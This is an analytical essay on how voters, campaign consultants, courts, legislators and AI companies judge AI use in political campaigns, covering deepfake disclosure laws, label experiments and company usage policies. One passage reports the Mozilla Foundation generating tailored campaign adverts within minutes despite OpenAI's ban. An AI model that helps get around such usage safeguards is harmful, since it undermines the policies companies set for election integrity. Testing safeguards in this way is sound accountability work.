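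The best evidence that the gap comes from knowledge is a deliberative poll in Norway. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people to consider using AI to decide where to settle refugees, which welfare-to-work programmes to offer and whether to grant parole. The study, which had a control group, found that participants were more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions after learning about them. Eriksson and colleagues report that people remained less favourable to AI in parole decisions than in the other two, so information raised support, but people still saw some decisions as different.

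The contrast with Meta's forum may come from differences in the proposals. The Norwegian participants judged public services, where learning how a system works might well be reassuring. Meta's participants judged several practices that depend on people not knowing about them, and learning about such a practice seems unlikely to make it more attractive. If that is right, voters who learned more about campaign AI might accept route planning and message testing but object even more to undisclosed clones.

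Later forums have moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. In October 2024, Meta and the Stanford lab consulted nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of 1,033 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). Meta reported in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that participants broadly supported personalized AI within limits.

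In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) took part in a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finalizing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

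The organizers of these forums compared participants with control groups rather than practitioners, so nobody can say exactly how far the public moved towards professional opinion. Participants became more favourable to AI in Norwegian public services and to chatbots that give users control, but less favourable to chatbots that use people's data without telling them. Companies that sell AI paid for or took part in most of the forums and helped decide what they discussed. Independent academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing materials for the 2025 industry forum, which reduces the risk of slanted information but not the sponsors' influence over the questions.

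### A study that could separate the explanations

A decisive study would ask consultants and voters about the same uses of AI in the same words. One use should be a labelled voice clone reading a candidate's genuine statement. Both groups would rate how acceptable each use is and say whether it is risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability. They would also answer factual questions that researchers had already settled by experiment, such as what share of listeners mistake a labelled clone for a real recording.

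The researchers would then give the true answers to a random half of each group. If the gap comes from ignorance on either side, it should shrink among the people who received the answers. If informed consultants and voters agree about how many listeners a clone misleads but still disagree about whether the clone is acceptable, ignorance of that fact can't be the reason.

Interests are harder to test, because researchers can't randomly assign voters to become consultants. They could vary what consultants stand to gain. Some consultants would read that voice cloning is likely to bring them more work, and others that clients will use it to manage without them. If money affects their judgment, the second group should find the same advert less ethical. Researchers could also ask consultants about AI in medicine, where they are patients like everyone else. If consultants are permissive about adverts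 but as cautious as other patients about diagnosis, that would suggest the influence of interest, or perhaps of special knowledge, and the information experiment could help to tell which.

The researchers could separate learning from selection by randomly choosing some consultants who seldom use AI, offering them training and a subscription, and comparing their views with those of similar colleagues six months later.

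A gap that remained after all of this would be good evidence of a difference in values. The ratings of the five qualities could then show what the difference is. Voters might rate a labelled clone as more dishonest than consultants do, or both groups might rate it as equally dishonest but voters might mind the dishonesty more.

Such a study would need more consultants than AAPC has surveyed. If the gap is 40 percentage points and information halves it, researchers would need about 200 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change: consultants and voters, with and without the information. That makes 400 consultants, nearly twice as many as answered the 2026 survey, and the tests of interest and experience would require more.

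The two groups could also deliberate together. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's law on AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. A similar event could include employers, doctors and landlords who use these systems, and also survey them before and after. This would show whether practitioners change their minds when they hear from the people these systems make decisions about.

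The organizers could also ask all participants who should make the rules. Meta asked 550 people in India and the United States that question in a November 2025 forum on wearable devices. Asking it before and after a joint discussion would show whether consultants and voters who still disagree about a cloned voice agree on who should decide.

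## How lawmakers have handled campaign AI, and whether disclosure settles the dispute

Most American legislatures that have acted on campaign AI let campaigns use it if they tell the audience. This is a compromise between consultants, who keep their tools, and voters, who get information that most of them want. Legislators also avoid deciding whether a cloned voice is wrong in itself.

Disclosure is also familiar. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that political adverts already carry disclaimers. By November 2024, 18 of the 20 states with laws on AI in election messages had chosen disclosure. The institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) reports that more than 90% of members voted for such bills in the Kentucky House and the South Dakota Senate.

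### What the state laws require

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* both count 31 states that now have laws on election deepfakes, including states where courts have blocked a law. NCSL lists three states that ban some deepfakes even with a label, and MultiState adds Oregon as a fourth.

Many of the laws apply only near an election, usually in the 90 days before it, though Texas uses 30. The required wording also varies. One California law, AB 2355, prescribes the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado also requires campaigns to record in the file's metadata which tool they used and when. Most states exempt news organizations, platforms and satire that a reasonable viewer would recognize.

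Penalties can be heavy. The Kansas Press Association reports that a Louisiana campaign risks a $2,000 fine and two years in prison if it omits a required warning and damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters. Maryland's maximum sentence for a prohibited deepfake is five years, but prosecutors must show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly and with an aim such as influencing a vote. They must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, but the law does not define "harm."

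Hawaii's Act 191 shows how the parts of such a law fit together, although a court has since struck it down. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026) sets out its text. The law covered a message that met four conditions:

1. It was an advertisement, meaning that it identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side.
2. It showed a person saying or doing something that the person had not said or done.
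3. It would lead a reasonable viewer or listener to believe that the person had.
4. Its maker had used AI or other digital technology.

Between February of an election year and the general election, nobody could distribute such a message with reckless disregard for the risk that it would harm a candidate or change how people voted.

An advert in which a clone reads a willing candidate's own statement seems to meet every condition. The candidate never spoke the words, a good clone would convince most listeners, and campaigns advertise to change how people vote. Under the fourth condition, a rival who used ordinary editing software to deceive viewers would also have needed a label, which answers one of the consultants' complaints about disclosure rules.

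A campaign could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. In an audio advert, someone had to read it at the beginning and the end. A campaign that made a clone from old speeches also had to direct listeners to the original recordings.

First offenders faced up to $1,000 in fines and 30 days in jail, according to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026). The person depicted could sue, as could any organization representing voters whom the advert was likely to deceive. The last provision let voters enforce the law, at least through a group acting for them.

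### What the courts objected to

The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics on social media, challenged Act 191. O'Brien wanted to share an AI-generated image of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The state argued that no reasonable viewer believes satire, so the law did not cover it. Judge Shanlyn Park disagreed, noting that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for real news.

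Park struck the law down in January 2026. Park applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its subject and treated some speakers more leniently than others. Under that test, a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had applied the same test to a California law, AB 2839. He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but he found that the state had narrower options. It could rely on defamation and privacy law, punish only false statements about when and how to vote, target lies that actually interfere with voting, or pay for public education.

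AB 2839 did exempt satire, but only if it carried a label, so Wiley's explanation that the law lacked an exemption is too simple. Mendez found that the required text would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". He also held that strict scrutiny applies even to a law that only requires transparency if it compels non-commercial speech. If other courts agree, disclosure requirements may be less legally secure than many legislators assume. A brief label on a paid campaign advert would still be easier to defend than a label that fills the screen of a satirical video.

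AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive deepfake sue. Mendez objected that this allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar", and suggested allowing only candidates actually harmed by false speech to sue. His concern about malicious lawsuits is reasonable, but his remedy would leave deceived voters with no claim of their own. A legislature could instead let an election agency sue on their behalf.

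A companion law, AB 2655, required social media platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates. Mendez struck it down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

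Minnesota's ban has fared better so far. In February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a decision not to suspend it, though the ruling concerned only temporary relief, MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports. In a separate case, a judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the ban but did not address the company's free-speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

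### Whether voters put speech first

The free-speech group FIRE and TechFreedom supported the satirists in California's appeal with their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). FIRE had also paid the polling company Morning Consult to ask 2,005 registered voters about AI and political speech in May 2025.

FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that 47% of respondents prioritized protecting free speech in politics, even if some deceptive content slipped through, while 37% prioritized stopping deceptive content. The title overstates this support, which falls short of a majority. In the same poll, 60% thought that sharing AI-generated content does more harm to elections than government regulation of it does.

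The choice between protecting speech and preventing deception also left out disclosure, which is meant to do both. A voter who wanted every deepfake labelled and none banned could have picked either answer.

Some voters may dislike an advert and still not want the government to punish the people who made it. Two thirds of the voters thought it unacceptable to use AI to show a candidate at an event the candidate never attended. More of them found even digitally softening a candidate's wrinkles unacceptable (39%) than acceptable (29%), but most consultants accept small edits to an advert.

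### Where the rules leave gaps

No federal rule fills the gaps between state laws. The Federal Election Commission declined to write one, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed one in 2024 but has not adopted it. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka writes that campaigns have to work with "outdated rules written for other problems".

Some state laws don't cover federal candidates either. Louisiana's law on campaign adverts excludes them, so a fabricated video of someone running for Congress needs no AI warning there.

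By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI, and about seven in ten carried no disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to the patchwork of state laws. The undisclosed share does not measure how many campaigns broke the law, because it includes uses other than deceptive impersonation. Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, shared unlabelled AI videos of himself and his opponents, often in comic-book scenes. FiftyPlusOne points out that California required no label if Pratt did not intend the videos to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

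Consultants dislike the patchwork too. AAPC's *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws* calls it costly and confusing.

It is harder to establish who shaped the wording of these laws. While Vermont's legislature was considering bill S.23, Adam Kuckuk of NCSL briefed its members on research into labels, saying that it was unclear whether labels work, that their effects are small, and that they may hurt the campaign that uses them (Kuckuk, 2025). A copy of Mendez's ruling was added to the bill's file the following January. Lawmakers therefore had access to evidence on both labels and legal risk, but neither document shows whether consultants, platforms or voters changed the text.

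The California case shows more clearly who argued over a law after it passed. The satirists faced the state, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center and NetChoice, a trade group for online platforms, filed briefs. Voters featured mainly in the state's evidence about how deepfakes affect their behaviour.

### Europe's two kinds of label

The European Union requires campaigns to disclose more than their use of AI. According to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*, every political advert since October 2025 has had to be labelled as such and disclose who paid for it, how much they spent and which election it concerns. These duties apply whether or not the campaign used AI. Campaigns also need people's explicit consent to target them, and may not use sensitive data such as political opinions for profiling.

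On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act began requiring a second kind of label, which must appear clearly on deepfakes and, in some cases, on AI-written text about matters of public interest. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on labelling in June 2026.

Under these rules, the cloned-voice advert would probably have to disclose its sponsor and its synthetic voice. The consent rule also addresses an objection that an AI label can't. More than half of Americans in the study by Jungherr and colleagues thought that using AI to tailor adverts to individuals violated a norm, and they would have just as much reason to object if a tailored advert were labelled.

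Six German parties went further by agreement in December 2024, promising to label AI-generated images, video and audio, and never to use deepfakes to put words in opponents' mouths. The AfD and the BSW refused to sign.

### What a label does to an advert

The AAPC Foundation tested the effect of labels with an advert for a fictional mayoral candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections. One version used no AI, while the other had the same script but used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

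Approval of the message fell sharply when the label appeared, even on the version without AI. Viewers also paid closer attention. The label reduced their trust when it was in large type, and many people missed it in small type. It was less likely to reduce trust among people more familiar with technology.

Campaigns & Elections gives no sample size or effect sizes, so readers cannot judge how sharp the fall was or how easily chance could have produced it. AAPC also has a stake in the answer because it opposes broad disclosure rules. According to the AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood*, professionals who create and test political messages designed the research. They know what real adverts look like, but many of them would benefit from weaker rules.

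An earlier and more independent study had a similar result. In 2024, New York University researchers showed more than 1,000 people adverts for fictional candidates. AI labels made viewers rate the promoted candidate as less trustworthy and less appealing, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* adds that this happened whether the AI use was deceptive or harmless, and that labelled attack adverts hurt the attacker more than the target.

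In commercial advertising, labels seem to do less damage. The research company MediaScience showed 900 Americans an AI-generated advert with one of four labels or none. Marketing Dive reports these results:

| Label | Realized the advert was AI-generated | Liked the advert | Positive about the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 63% | 51% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% |
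| Text in seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% |

If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, and two groups could differ by up to ten points by chance alone. The rise in awareness from 36% to 49% is therefore probably real. Viewers also probably liked the advert less with an icon than with a text label, but the differences in liking between the labelled adverts and the unlabelled one could be due to chance. The study could also have missed a real five-point fall in how people felt about the brand. MediaScience has an interest in the result, since it runs an AI video platform and advertisers may be more willing to use AI if labels are harmless.

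The studies don't necessarily conflict. Few viewers care whether the actors in a snack advert exist, but a fake voice or face may matter more in a political advert because it is meant to make viewers trust a person rather than like a product.

### Two ways to read the fall in approval

AAPC concludes that generic labels mislead voters. In its experiment, AI changed the candidate's voice and face but not the message, yet viewers approved of the message less. The label's wording also covers everything from a retouched photograph to an invented confession, so viewers may have assumed the worst.

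The other reading is that viewers understood the label and acted on it. Many voters object to a synthetic voice even when they know about it, and they may reasonably think less of a candidate who uses one. A campaign that loses support after disclosing its methods has no obvious right to that support.

The version without AI can't show whether viewers would misunderstand a true label. Its label was false, so the fall in approval shows only that viewers believed it.

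Other research gives each side some support. In one of the experiments the Kansas Press Association describes, people rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate. That fits AAPC's view, because using AI doesn't make a headline false. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) draws that conclusion from testing labels on 1,601 Americans. People evidently don't discount everything with an AI label. They may judge a written argument on its merits but treat a voice or a face as evidence that something happened.

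In a better experiment, researchers would ask viewers what they think the label means. The label misleads viewers if many wrongly conclude that the candidate does not hold the stated position, but it informs them if they know exactly which parts AI generated and still disapprove. Another group should see a neutral caption of the same size, to test whether any text that appears suddenly lowers approval.

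AAPC's *Meaningful Disclosure Framework* recommends specific labels such as "Dramatization" or "Synthetic voice". It also has consultants ask whether the content implies a factual claim, whether there is independent evidence for that claim and, if not, whether the content itself serves as the evidence. If it does, the advert is fabricated evidence, and AAPC tells members not to distribute it, even with a label.

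This approach has support outside the profession. In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue that liars can get around a narrow definition of AI by switching to tools it doesn't cover, while a broad definition includes ordinary photo editing. They report that election officials now worry more about fake evidence of fraud, such as altered footage of ballot counting, than about fake candidate adverts.

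But the framework is more lenient than AAPC's members. It requires no label when a voice clone reads an approved script with the candidate's consent, whereas most members in the 2026 survey called an undisclosed voice clone unethical. The survey did not mention consent, which may explain part of the difference.

The framework might also permit the Schumer video. Its words came from a real interview, and AAPC makes disclosure optional when independent evidence supports a claim. A critic could reply that the invented grin changed Schumer's tone, which AAPC's definition of "material fabrication" covers.

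### Which objections a label can answer

A label can address the objection that listeners will mistake a voice clone for a recording, but only if they notice the label, and many may not. About half of MediaScience's viewers did not realize the advert was AI-generated even when a text label stayed on screen throughout.

A labelled advert can still use an opponent's face without permission or make a false accusation. Louisiana's warning explains how a campaign made an advert, so an advert about an invented scandal complies with the disclosure rule if it carries the right wording, though the target may still be able to sue for defamation.

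A label lets voters who object to cloning itself hold it against the candidate. If legislators intend voters to judge for themselves, a fall in the candidate's approval may mean that disclosure is working. But many voters who object will still vote for the candidate whose policies they prefer.

Only a ban would give these voters what they want, and an American court would probably apply strict scrutiny to it. The narrower laws that Mendez suggested would cover false voting information and lies that cause concrete harm. A willing candidate's clone reading a genuine statement falls into neither category. A label may be the most that voters can get from the law for that advert, although most of them object to the clone even when it is labelled.

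## How AI companies weigh professional and public judgment

AI companies can forbid campaign adverts that an American legislature probably could not, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private firms. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted political campaigning with their models. OpenAI still forbids most campaign messaging, while Anthropic now allows it unless it is deceptive.

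### OpenAI's limits on campaign messaging

An early version of OpenAI's rules prohibited political uses such as writing fundraising emails, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a user's post on the company's forum. The post quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, telling The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". After the newspaper contacted OpenAI, the company changed the wording to prohibit high volumes of campaign material.

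Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI barred people from building applications for campaigning and lobbying. It said it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. The Mozilla Foundation tested the policy with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and, within about five minutes, generated campaign adverts tailored to different kinds of people.

An October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* listed political campaigning alongside fraud and impersonation, under a general ban on manipulating people, exploiting them or interfering with their rights. A consultant who considers persuasion honest work could reasonably object to campaigning being grouped with fraud and impersonation.

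The current rules are more precise. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT for research, planning, budgets and internal memos, and for help with a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to write mass emails and texts, choose which voters get which message, or run a chatbot that talks to the public. A message tailored to a group of voters is not allowed even if a person checks it.

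Television adverts are harder to classify. OpenAI lets people draft "scripts" for a person to deliver, but a script that an actor reads to two million viewers is also campaign messaging at scale. The ad maker Trent Wisecup uses Gemini and Claude to grade his scripts. It is unclear whether he could use ChatGPT for the same work.

OpenAI's reason for the restrictions has also changed. In 2024 the reason was a lack of evidence about persuasion, which researchers could in principle supply. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) instead keeps the ban in place while "the public, policymakers, campaigns, and companies" develop norms for AI in politics. This gives both practitioners and the public a part in the decision. But OpenAI cites no survey of either group and doesn't explain how it will know when the norms are ready, so the company will make that judgment.

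### Anthropic's shift from campaigning to deception

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, banned people from using its models to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, including by asking for votes or donations. A separate clause covered lobbying. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) added that Claude could not make deepfakes because it produced only text. Anthropic later found that a small share of election-related conversations had broken its rules. Most of these violations involved political campaigning of the kind that campaigns ordinarily do.

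Anthropic dropped the general ban in September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the ban was a response to the unknown risks of AI-generated content for democracy, but that users had complained it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy prohibited deception, disruption of elections, and the targeting of individual voters, which Anthropic regarded as invasive.

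A year later, Anthropic also dropped its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", according to a comparison of the old and new texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic announced the new policy on 8 October 2026, but it did not take effect until 12 November, so the old rule applied until after the midterms.

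Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the company's yearly policy revisions to customer feedback and its models' growing capabilities. It says Anthropic added a section on deceptive campaigns because state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. These are good reasons to prohibit fake accounts, but they don't explain why tailoring an honest advert to an individual voter should be acceptable in 2026 when it was invasive in 2025.

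Campaign consultants are only some of Anthropic's customers, and they benefited from both changes. The three activities Anthropic mentioned in 2025 suggest that researchers, teachers and writers had complained. Receiving the adverts does not make someone a customer, and Anthropic does not cite recipients' views in explaining the 2025 change.

Google and Meta have also concentrated on deception. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but has no general ban on campaigning. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid disinformation and impersonating people without their consent. Meta has less power to enforce those terms because people can download Llama and run it on their own computers. It has more control over its advertising business, and in November 2023 it barred political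 advertisers from using its generative AI tools to make adverts.

### How the rules compare with what each group accepts

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* currently prohibits undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a real candidate. A labelled clone of a willing candidate's voice seems to comply, since the candidate has approved it and the audience has been told. OpenAI's rules would exclude the same clone from a campaign advert, even with a label, because the advert is an audio message promoting a candidate.

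| Use of AI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Consultants | Voters or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising emails | Banned | Allowed, but automated mass messages may not conceal that AI produced them | 69% call them ethical | 51% find them unacceptable without disclosure |
| Labelled clone of a willing candidate's voice | Banned in campaign messages | Apparently allowed | 48% call a similar use ethical | 80% find it unacceptable |
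| Adverts tailored to individuals | Banned | No specific ban since November 2026 | No comparable figure | 58% see a norm violation |
| Undisclosed fake video of an opponent | Banned | Banned | The AAPC's code bans it | 95% find it unacceptable |

OpenAI's rules are closer to voters' judgments on the labelled clone and the tailored adverts. Anthropic's are closer to the consultants' code, and both treat deception as the main wrong. These similarities don't show that either company followed the group whose judgments its rules resemble. OpenAI may be more worried about its reputation because ChatGPT has a far larger public following. A company that sells mainly to businesses has more reason to avoid rules that interfere with ordinary work.

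Consultants use both companies' products heavily. In the May 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, 82% of Democrats used Claude and 74% of Republicans used ChatGPT. Across both parties, 22% used AI for voter targeting and 18% for chatbots or automated replies to voters. Anthropic's policy at the time banned voter targeting. The survey did not record which product people used for which task, so it can't show that anyone broke a rule. But 59% used AI for drafting, and a ChatGPT user who goes from drafting a candidate's speech to drafting a fundraising email has moved from a use OpenAI allows to one it prohibits, perhaps without noticing.

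Few people now seem to break Anthropic's election rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week, or around five, contained requests that violated the rules. The figure comes from the consumer app, but a firm that sells campaign software would normally connect to the model directly. It also can't be compared with the figures for 2024, because the most common violation then, political campaigning, is no longer a violation.

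The change affects the models as well as the written rules. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports testing the company's models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, with creating campaign content counted as legitimate. Refusing to write a campaign leaflet would therefore have lowered a model's score in April 2026, although the same refusal would have followed the rules in 2024.

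### Patients, claimants and readers

Anthropic gives affected people more protection when AI is used outside politics. Under its current policy, a qualified person must review an AI recommendation before anyone uses it to diagnose a patient, reject a tenant or decide a benefit claim. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the patient, tenant or claimant must be told that AI was involved.

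The benefit rules guard more against wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. Where the law permits, an agency can let AI grant a claim in full without human review, but a person must review any rejection, reduced amount or approval with conditions. This suits claimants who want both speed and protection. Its value depends on how carefully officials review these decisions in practice, and an official who approves 200 rejections an hour cannot examine each one properly.

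The policy requires less disclosure in medicine than the public wants. It requires that patients be told if AI helped produce a diagnosis, and 81% of Americans want to be told. But the requirement does not cover internal drafting and summaries, so a doctor could probably use Claude to write up an appointment without mentioning it, although 72% want to know when AI takes notes.

News readers have lost a protection. The 2024 policy treated automatically generated journalism as a high-risk use that required human review and disclosure. Rijo reports that published content of this kind is no longer on the high-risk list. The general ban on misleading people about where content comes from still applies, but a news site that publishes accurate AI-written articles under its own name may no longer need an editor to read them first. Only 12% of people in the Reuters Institute's six countries were comfortable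 with news made entirely by AI.

### What doctors and other experts decide

Companies consult professionals differently when they decide how a model should answer. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions. It scores answers in 5,000 conversations against more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. An answer might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for recommending a dangerous dose.

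Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Another AI model checks which criteria an answer meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest total the answer could have earned. Suppose a question has two positive criteria, worth 10 and 5 points, and one negative criterion worth −8. An answer that meets only the first positive criterion and makes the penalized mistake scores (10 − 8) / 15, or about 13%.

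The physicians therefore influence what OpenAI counts as a good answer. Some of their decisions are plainly medical, such as which symptoms are an emergency. But when they assign points, they also judge what matters. A doctor might give seven points to urging the patient to see a professional and two to explaining the test result, while a patient who has waited six weeks for an appointment might reverse them. The UK Supreme Court found the same mixture of fact and value in *Montgomery*. Patients did not write the criteria, but OpenAI could have asked them to assign the points after doctors had settled the medical questions.

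OpenAI also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it announced in October 2025 with eight members, all researchers and clinicians who study subjects such as mental health, child development and people's relationship with technology. OpenAI chose the members to advise it on what healthy use of AI looks like. A council like this can give a company unwelcome advice but can't stop a product, and OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions.

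In election policy, experts mostly test rules that the company has already written. For its 2024 rules, Anthropic worked with outside specialists who asked Claude questions about voting and looked for misinformation, bias and ways the model could be abused. These tests could show that a safeguard was failing, but they were not designed to settle whether Claude should write campaign adverts at all.

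### Asking the public to write the rules

The best-known attempt to involve the public in drafting principles for an AI model is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans took part through Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organizers combined the statements with broad support into a public constitution, a list of principles for training a model.

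About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour to encourage, while the company's version more often described bad behaviour to avoid.

Anthropic then trained two small models, one on its own constitution and one on the public's. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, which removes one practical objection to using the public's principles. The model trained on the public's constitution also showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the version for its Claude 3 models.

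Polis is good at finding common ground, and the organizers left out statements that divided the participants. This may not matter much for a chatbot's general behavior, but it is a serious limitation for a disputed use such as the cloned voice, where any decision will go against someone. The participants were also members of the general public, so the exercise gave no separate weight to the people affected by a particular use.

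OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects and gave their reasons. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by the Model Spec. The two mostly agreed, and the company revised the document in some places where they did not. It declined to relax its limits on tailored political content, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting.

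Here the company was stricter than the people it consulted, although in other surveys the public has been hostile to tailored campaign adverts. This may be because people ranking a chatbot's answers think as users, who may want help with a letter to sway a neighbour, whereas people asked about campaigns think as the targets. A company that consults people only as users of its product may therefore get more permissive answers than the same people would give as voters.

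In 2026 Anthropic has consulted organizations about political speech. It has again turned to the Collective Intelligence Project, along with the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle freedom of expression. These groups may represent public concerns well, but no random sample of voters chose them. Meta and other companies have joined deliberative forums that do recruit ordinary people, but the results of those forums are also advisory.

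### Who can overrule the company

None of the groups described here could force a company to change a rule it wanted to keep. The physicians come closest, because their criteria directly affect a score that engineers try to raise, but OpenAI commissioned the test and can decide how much weight to give the score. By Arnstein's standard, the public exercises are consultation.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the final decision, partly because they can act quickly. In October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that requests for pictures of election interference would now produce cartoon-like illustrations, so that nobody could pass them off as photographs. A public panel could not have met, learned about the problem and voted in time. Companies may also have to answer in court for what their products do, so they can fairly hesitate to let people who would bear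 none of the liability set their rules.

The need to act quickly is a better reason for emergency measures than for permanent rules. Anthropic revises its policy about once a year and announced the latest version five weeks before it took effect. That schedule leaves enough time to publish a draft and ask people who receive campaign messages for comments.

AI companies also have users in many countries with different norms. A panel of Americans has no obvious right to decide what a party in Pakistan may broadcast. Leaving the decision to the company doesn't solve this problem, because companies usually apply one rule everywhere. Imran Khan's party had his permission to clone his voice for a speech and labelled the voice as cloned. OpenAI's current restrictions would still forbid the party to make such a speech with OpenAI's tools if the speech promoted the party, whatever Pakistani voters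 thought.

Competition gives campaigns more influence than voters over AI companies' rules. A campaign that dislikes one company's rules can switch to another, as Kennedy's did with its chatbot in 2024. Woolley and Trauthig found that many of the consultants they interviewed felt compelled to use AI because they feared falling behind their rivals, so a strict company can expect to lose some of them. A voter who dislikes a lenient company's rules can cancel any subscription they have, but will still receive adverts made with its models.

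The largest customers can seek different terms as well as take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's policy allows it to negotiate different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. A benefits agency might qualify for such a contract, but the people claiming benefits would have no part in the negotiation, even though it could determine how the software handles their claims.

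People outside the industry sometimes get an AI company to change a rule. OpenAI rewrote its campaigning policy after a newspaper contacted the company, though the new version made clear that campaigns could use its tools for more than the old wording suggested. Legislators can go further by imposing a rule the company must follow. OpenAI supports a bill in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, that would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill would apply to campaigns no matter which company's model they used, but it would not settle what honest campaigns may do with AI.
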